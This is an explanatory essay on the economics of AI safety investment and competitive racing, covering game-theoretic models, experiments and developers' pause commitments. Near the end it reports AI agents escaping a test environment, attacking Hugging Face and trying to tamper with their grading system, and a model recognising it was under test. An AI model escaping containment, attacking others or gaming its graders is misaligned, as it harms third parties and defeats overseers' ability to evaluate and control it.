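A client's cost for each unit it sells is a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β, where a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model and b measures how much the client can save by reducing accidents. The bracket is the client's total useful safety data. Its own data, k, counts in full. The provider's data, n, counts for less because it is general rather than specific to the client's business. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the general data transfers. If ρ is ½, 25 units of the provider's data are worth √25, or 5, units of the client's own data. The exponent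 β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows. Tsoy takes the form of this equation from *scaling laws*, the regular patterns researchers have found between the amount of training data and a model's errors.

Each client adds data until the next unit would cost as much as it saves. Tsoy calls this target k_m. The client counts the provider's contribution towards the target and pays for the rest itself. When the provider contributes more, each client saves money and will accept a higher fee, so the provider can earn money from safety even though accidents cost it nothing.

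But the provider gets only part of the saving. It bargains over the fee after it has spent the money, so the client has no reason to hand over the whole saving. The two split it according to their bargaining power.

#### A worked example

In this example, ten clients pay a flat subscription. The provider's bargaining power is ½, so it gets half of any gain, and ρ is also ½. Each unit of data is a thousand examples and costs $1,000, no matter who collects it.

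If the provider collects n units, each client can do without √n units of its own. The ten clients together save 10√n, and the provider receives half of that, 5√n, in higher fees. One more unit then brings it about 2.5/√n and costs it 1. It stops when these are equal, which happens when √n is 2.5 and n is 6.25. Tsoy's formula gives the same answer in one line:

(10 × ½ × ½)² = 6.25

The 10 is the number of clients that benefit. One ½ is the provider's share of the gain. The other is ρ, which appears because each extra unit of general data helps the clients less than the last. The square comes from the exponent 1/(1 − ρ), which equals 2 when ρ is ½.

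If the provider and its clients acted as a single business, the bargaining share would drop out of the calculation because the whole saving would count, and the best amount of data to collect would be (10 × ½)² = 25. When they bargain as separate businesses, the provider collects a quarter of that amount.

In this example, the provider's decision to collect less data causes no extra accidents, because the clients add enough of their own to reach their target. Suppose the target is 12. The provider's 6.25 units are worth 2.5 to each client, so each client adds 9.5. If the provider collected 25 units, they would be worth 5 to each client, and each would add only 7. The provider would spend $18,750 more and the clients together would spend $25,000 less, so collecting only 6.25 units wastes $6,250 on duplicated work. These figures hold only if the target is above 5, so that the clients would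 still add their own data if the provider collected 25 units.

The example assumes a flat subscription, whereas Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much its customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit. A fee for each use raises the cost of everything the client sells, which drives some of its customers to rivals. The client therefore resists such a fee more strongly, and the provider recovers less of what it spends on safety. If the clients' products are moderately similar (½ on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical), the provider's level falls from 6.25 to about 4.1.

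#### Why the clients do so much

Clients tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, but some of those extra sales come from other agencies, so they add to its own sales without adding to the industry's. With ten moderately similar clients and β equal to 1, competing clients choose a target of 12, while the target that maximises joint profit is 6.

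| | Provider's data | Its worth to each client | Data each client adds | Each client's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts separately | 6.25 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Provider collects the joint optimum, clients still compete | 25 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Everyone acts to maximise joint profit | 25 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

A cartel of travel agencies would thus have the most efficient provider and the most accidents. Competition between clients improves safety here, and their investment is excessive only in the sense that it exceeds what is best for profits. If one also counts what consumers gain from the clients' products, the best target in the example is about 11.6, very close to what competition produces. That figure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Including it would normally raise the target, but Tsoy shows that it could also lower it. Safer models make clients more efficient,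 so they sell more, and if training cannot remove some of the harm, more sales mean more of that harm.

#### What the model leaves out

The result is encouraging for small accidents, but it depends on several assumptions. It assumes that the clients are identical and that the AI gives them only a modest advantage, so none of them can use it to drive the others out of business. If clients do no safety training of their own, perhaps because they lack the staff or data, nobody makes up for the provider's low investment, which can then lead to more accidents.

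Tsoy's model also has only one provider. Tsoy sketches a version with several, in which they charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety. However, no provider in that version gains by releasing an AI model early, so it leaves out the pressure to race. Tsoy also models compulsory safety levels, which never reduce total safety investment in the model, but assumes that the regulator enforces them perfectly.

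The model's largest omission is catastrophic risk. Scaling laws describe frequent small errors, and a developer cannot learn from the frequency of an event that has never happened. The model also counts only the accident costs that fall on the client, so it includes an injury to a stranger only if the injury brings the client a fine or bad publicity.

### Harms that escape the market

According to Bengio and colleagues, companies have too little reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed, hard to trace to its source, or borne by third parties. Many of the harms people fear from AI have at least one of these features.

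A diffuse harm is small for each person but large in total. If AI-written text gradually makes people less willing to believe what they read online, everyone is harmed, but too little for any individual to complain or sue. Askell and colleagues give this example and note that it would be difficult to hold any one company responsible.

Some harms appear long after a product is sold. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor and its pupils grow up worse at solving problems on their own. The school may not find out for ten years. By then the developer will have sold many newer products, and the staff who approved the tutor may have left. Some of the people harmed by today's decisions might not have been born yet, so they cannot boycott the companies responsible.

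Other harms are immediate and severe, but nobody can tell which company to blame. A hospital whose network has been attacked may never learn whether the intruder used a model, let alone which one. Even if it does, the developer, the firm that built an application on the model and the person who typed the request all played a part. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with AI.

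Third parties have some protection when the same fault also threatens the customer. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake defect, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Drivers want working brakes for their own safety, and this protects pedestrians too. Deliberate misuse is different because the customer wants the harm, so a developer with weaker safeguards has an advantage in that sale. Facial recognition raised the same problem earlier, and Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology. Askell and colleagues explain that a company might do this because safeguards against misuse can cost more than they earn, even if the company would like to have them.

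Customers do not always protect themselves either, because they often cannot tell how safe a model is. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as the originals on standard tests, so a buyer comparing scores would not have noticed the problem, and many users would probably have liked the warmer model more. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer to an airline passenger, who cannot inspect the aircraft's software. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but waiting is a poor plan if the harm cannot be undone.

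The problem is worse when many customers share a model. A few models now support services in health care, finance and education, so a single flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. A bank deciding how much to spend on safety considers its own losses. It has no reason to consider that a hospital using the same model could fail at the same time, when the same engineers would be needed to help both.

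Concern for reputation gives companies less reason to make AI safe when they share that reputation with their competitors. Anthropic has warned that an incident at any developer could damage the whole industry, Boston 25 News reported. If so, a careless company would bear only part of the reputational damage it caused, while a careful one might suffer for an accident it didn't cause. Both then have less to gain from being careful, unless customers can tell them apart.

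Many of these problems exist in other industries that sell complicated products to people who cannot inspect them. Drug companies, for example, have a lot to gain from reaching the market first. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they do not compete by cutting safety tests is that regulation, liability, industry standards and customers together have made safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them. AI developers faced little of this pressure in 2019. They face more now, but they still decide for themselves how long most safety work should take, and they watch their rivals as they decide.

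## When does competition make companies take more risk than they want?

Competition may lead a company to release a model earlier than it would if it had the market to itself. In the launch example above, the developer skipped six weeks of testing mostly because it feared losing customers to a rival. Most of that expected loss would have disappeared if the rival had waited too.

*Racing* means developing at full speed because rivals do, at the expense of safety work. *Pacing* means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Companies may all prefer pacing and still race, because none of them can slow the others down. Whether this happens depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is and on what each company knows about the others.

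### Two companies, two choices

A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or wait. If both wait, nothing changes. A developer that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it gains a great deal, and the other loses as much. If both race, each is equally likely to win. But the winner may lose control of its AI, and then both suffer a disaster.

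In this invented example, winning is worth 100, losing is worth -100 and a disaster is worth -900 to each company. The table shows company A's average result at a 5% and a 20% risk of losing control. Company B faces the same choices.

| Company A | Company B | A's result at 5% risk | A's result at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Waits | 50 | −100 |
| Waits | Races | −140 | −260 |
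| Races | Races | −45 | −180 |

At 5% risk, A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 50 instead of 0 if B waits, and −45 instead of −140 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets −45. If both had waited, each would have got 0. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, the clearest case of companies taking a risk that neither wants.

At 20% risk, A prefers to wait if B waits, since racing alone would give it −100, but it still prefers to race if B races. The game now has two *equilibria*, combinations of choices where neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each goes after a rabbit instead if he doubts the other.

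With these numbers, the game changes at a risk of 10%, which is 100 / (100 + 900). The essay points out that the cost of losing does not affect this figure. If B is waiting, A cannot lose the race, so A only has to weigh the prize against the disaster. Below 10%, each company would gain by breaking an agreement to wait, so the agreement needs enforcement. Above 10%, each company mainly needs to be sure that the other is waiting.

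### The first formal model

Real developers choose how careful to be, as well as whether to race or wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on.

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 − *e* from a rival's success, where *e* is *enmity*. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and no more than a disaster if *e* is 1.

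Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. The cost is that the team is more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. It wins one time in *n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The two are equal when

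*s* = μ / (*en*)

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety of ½, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of ½, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because a team then gains less by reducing safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%. The leader can see how close its rival is, and if the gap is small, it cuts safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

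*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. A company that expects to benefit from a rival's donations has less to fear from losing, but this works only if the winner keeps its promise. If the companies pledge half the prize and value the donated half as much as their own money, enmity falls from 1 to ½, and the 67% risk falls to about 42%.

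In Armstrong's model each team chooses its safety once, so no team can notice a rival speeding up and respond.

### When two companies can pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and respond. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1.

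No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. The hazard generally grows as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

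Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller proportional rate β. If both firms advance together, their profits grow at a rate of α − β per unit of progress. Development costs nothing.

#### What each course is worth

Start with both firms exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they run no risk. With a discount rate of *r*, each dollar of current annual profit is worth

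1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If they race, profits grow at the full α − β. But the firms may lose everything at any moment, and a constant hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. The real hazard may change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the real hazard.

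Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed, so *g* is 0.5, and α − β is 0.10. Pacing together then does at least as well once the effective hazard reaches 0.05 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, that is roughly a 5% annual chance of disaster.

#### Why racing can survive anyway

Above that level, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing may be one too. If two firms have equally capable models and one slows down while the other keeps racing, the rival's model becomes the more capable one. That model keeps moving away from the threshold at the same speed as before, so the firm that slowed loses profits without making anyone safer.

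A firm that starts with a lead can gain some safety by slowing, but it loses more than each of two firms that slow together. When both slow, each gives up growth but is harmed less by its rival's growth, so its net loss is (1 − *g*)(α − β). A leader that slows alone loses (1 − *g*)α, so racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds that amount.

For example, if α is 0.25, β is 0.15 and the discount rate is 0.15, with a constant hazard above the threshold, the lower cutoff is 0.05 and the upper cutoff is 0.125. The table gives the value of each course of action in years of current profit.

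| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 10 | Only racing |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 10 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, companies take more risk than they want. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Even this difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the firm race.

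In the top row, the companies earn more by racing, even after allowing for the chance of disaster, so competition isn't making them take a risk they don't want. But they count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, so the public would want them to pace at a much lower hazard. An agreement between the companies would not help, because they would not want to make one.

The reassuring result in the bottom row depends on companies knowing how large the hazard is and acting in time. If their models are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up may sacrifice so much growth, and expose them to danger for so long, that they would race even under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs in the example. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they fall from 0.05 to 0.01 and from 0.125 to 0.025, because companies then give up very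 little speed by pacing.

#### Hidden progress

Firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if it catches the other speeding. But AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races for that long gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival reacts. It keeps this lead during the race that follows, which weakens the threat.

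Between the two cutoffs, the companies keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.08, the lag can be as long as about four and a half years, far longer than any developer is likely to keep a model to itself. With a hazard of 0.055, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about eight months. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the companies only slightly prefer pacing.

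Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the risk, but the two models differ in what a team can do with the information. In the older model, a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its own safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can use the information to punish cheating, which gives its rival less reason to cheat. The newer result probably fits frontier developers better, because they repeatedly release models and respond to one another's releases. It may not fit a final race in which the first to finish wins permanently.

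### The prize and the shared danger

The prize for being first can push companies to go too fast. So can the *hazard externality*, which means that a company bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan imagines three developers in a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later model less dangerous, so going slowly can help. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and the earlier a developer finishes, the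 better its odds of winning.

Three racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that sets the same research share for all three, at the level that maximizes their joint profits, lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. That share is only 0.06%, which is close to a ban on capability research. The takeoff still finishes because computing power doubles every six months, so the same share provides more of it each year.

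Gan measures the two forces by how much safety a company must gain before it will accept another month of delay. Under the common rule, developers accept a month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving their profits later. A developer choosing for itself counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, bringing the total to about 8.3, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

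| Who decides, and what they count | Share of computing for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

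Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point gap that the common rule would close. The externality matters too. If Gan removes it first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap.

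#### What Gan assumes

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative. Gan also assumes, rather than predicts, that developers will spend half their computing power on capability research, then works out how strongly the prize would have to depend on speed to explain that choice. A one-year lead would have to multiply a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of computing power are also assumptions.

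Gan also reports a lower case, in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe and a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it before the externality and 20% if Gan removes it after. The average is 44%, so in this case the externality matters slightly more than the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no version of the contest can make developers choose the assumed 50%. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't cover a takeoff at full speed, for which the figure should be higher, but they are a reason not to treat the headline case as a forecast.

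The finding that racing is riskier than a common rule is more robust than the exact size of the difference. If every developer has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1% under the common rule but still 53.6% under racing, because developers use some of the extra safety to go faster. If one developer alone slows to the common-rule share, its rivals reduce their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

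#### More competitors

In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Its firms divide scarce resources between safety and the speed at which they approach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can. The paper finds that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety.

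They also find that each firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms face an industry-wide prisoner's dilemma, in which they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

More competitors usually mean lower prices and more choice, but they can also push companies to take more risk, so governments that want a competitive AI industry face a trade-off. The models may overstate this effect because they leave out customers who switch to a safer company.

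### People and language models in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people behave as these models assume. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately: 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development.

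The game lasted at least five rounds, and then each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 if there was a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

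In a game of average length, nine rounds, two people who always chose safe development would finish with 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Participants still often chose unsafe development in all three groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, but the data from 338 participants did not support them. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and those who liked gambling in a separate test were no more likely to play unsafe. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rival's moves. In a level race between two players who had both been playing safe, an unsafe move by one raised the other's odds of playing unsafe next by roughly 80%.

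The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafe again. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would have taken without one. It also didn't test shared danger, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

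Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People also varied more in how they played. A computer analysis found eleven common patterns of play, and people used all of them, while the two Claude models' play fell almost entirely into two of them.

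The models may not have understood the game, so differences in their play don't show that some companies' models are more reckless than others. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the game was the same. Calling the choices "safe" and "unsafe" could also push a model towards the answer it was trained to give. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would advise a real company.

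### The case that the race is overdrawn

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, accept that companies sometimes compete by cutting safety, as happened in the American steamboat, mining, meatpacking, clothing and aviation industries. They consider AI races an old problem with a known solution, because the race ends once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety.

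Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is self-driving cars, a market where accidents hurt the companies that caused them. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, had worse results and lost its licence, which they think is largely why it fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it.

The example is a good one, but a regulator, not the market, took away Cruise's licence. It is also easy to tell where a car crash happened and who made the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where harm is hard to trace, TikTok put pressure on its competitors to copy its recommendation system, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others to be like social media, so they want separate rules for each sector. That seems right for a medical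 chatbot or a trading program. It helps less with a general model that can break into computer networks, because a hospital regulator has no power over the company that trained it.

They also doubt that a lead in capability is very decisive. They think a better model produces large benefits and risks only once people have built products with it and organisations have learned to use them, and they expect this to take decades. If so, a company gains little by finishing a few months before its rivals. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

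The commercial evidence is mixed on how much a developer loses by releasing late. Most large business customers already work with several developers, so a latecomer can still win their business. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a developer that releases late loses a lot of money even if it can recover later.

Much of the disagreement is about where the danger lies. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with accidents in the use of AI, where the careless company often suffers the consequences. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from training more capable systems with unknown properties, and a catastrophe ruins careful and careless developers alike. Someone who thinks that kind of catastrophe is very unlikely can accept the math in the race models and still not worry much about racing.

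#### What companies have done and said

Press reports suggest that competition has shortened safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, down from several months. People familiar with the tests blamed the pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and the number of days alone does not show how much the tests missed.

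Executives have also linked the timing of releases to their rivals. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition and wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. This shows that a rival can make a developer go faster, but not that the developer would have preferred to wait. In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model to allow more safety tests, which a company under irresistible pressure would not have done. OpenAI released the model within weeks, so it gave up fairly little by waiting.

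The best evidence that companies are taking more risk than they want comes from their own leaders. In September 2026, some weeks after employees of frontier developers published a statement on pacing, Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. This fits the middle row of the table, where everyone would rather pace but nobody wants to go first. But leaders give up nothing by supporting a slowdown that has not begun, and critics quoted by Fudenberg and Koh suspect that government action to slow development would mainly protect the leading companies. Gan points out that the White House Accord several developers signed that month sets no limit on speed.

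## Can companies hold back, alone or by agreement?

A developer that thinks AI development is moving too fast may lose customers if it slows down alone, and may break competition law if it agrees with its rivals to slow down together. Several developers have promised to hold back anyway, and a few have stopped some of their work for weeks at a time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It relied on *if-then commitments*. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place. The company described the first sets of safeguards in detail and left those for much more capable models until later. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful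 models" if Anthropic's models improve faster than its safeguards.

Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce this. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended such commitments as the safety equivalent of an early product release, which a company tries out and improves as it notices problems. He argued that waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He also suggested that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour than to how often companies revise their frameworks, but a revision can weaken a commitment as easily as strengthen it.

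Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safety commitments, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, because the three-month schedule had left its teams too little time for thorough tests. In May 2025 it decided that its next level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger at that level came mostly from users getting round the safeguards. It began applying those safeguards to its models the same month.

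Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were less clear than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The unclear evidence gave Anthropic a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A single company also could not put in place some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model from the most capable intelligence services was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

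Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it can match them. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is a few months behind, which is when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. Both promises also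 depend on clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic is free to go ahead if it is unsure what rivals are doing.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's defence is that it always called the policy a living document and that it changed the promise openly, before it had to act on it. That is true, but because the promise was never tested, nobody knows whether Anthropic would have paused when a pause became expensive.

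The promise may still have done some good while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* agrees that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

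### The six-week delay

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic partly paused. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed *pretraining* (the initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

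He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier.

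The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small presumably because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods to use in the training run that starts in January.

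Amodei and the AI Futures Project measured different things. A company can give up a large part of its commercial lead without postponing dangerous AI by much. The estimate also leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. If six weeks of security work prevents the theft of the model, the delay is worth far more than two or three extra days.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Each wait interrupts the process by which one model helps build the next. Lifland expects this to achieve more than the training delay if the company keeps it up throughout a takeoff, postponing full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone automated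 AI research by about two months. All these estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they come from forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development soon.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Anthropic could also end the offer without breaking a promise, since Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments.

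OpenAI has also stopped work without waiting for its rivals. In July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says OpenAI then paused part of its training and work on its next model, Astra. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a later version after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

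Leading developers can evidently pause some work for a few weeks, but a pause that short may not settle the question that prompted it. Rodriguez says outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model often recognised it was being tested, and OpenAI released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

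### Owners, investors and staff

Whether a company keeps a promise to hold back depends partly on who owns it and who works there. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its business affects. OpenAI's business, which a nonprofit foundation controls, has the same form. This form legally protects directors who sacrifice profit for safety, but it does not require them to do so. Both companies are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders, and not the people a disaster would hurt, can sue over how directors strike the balance.

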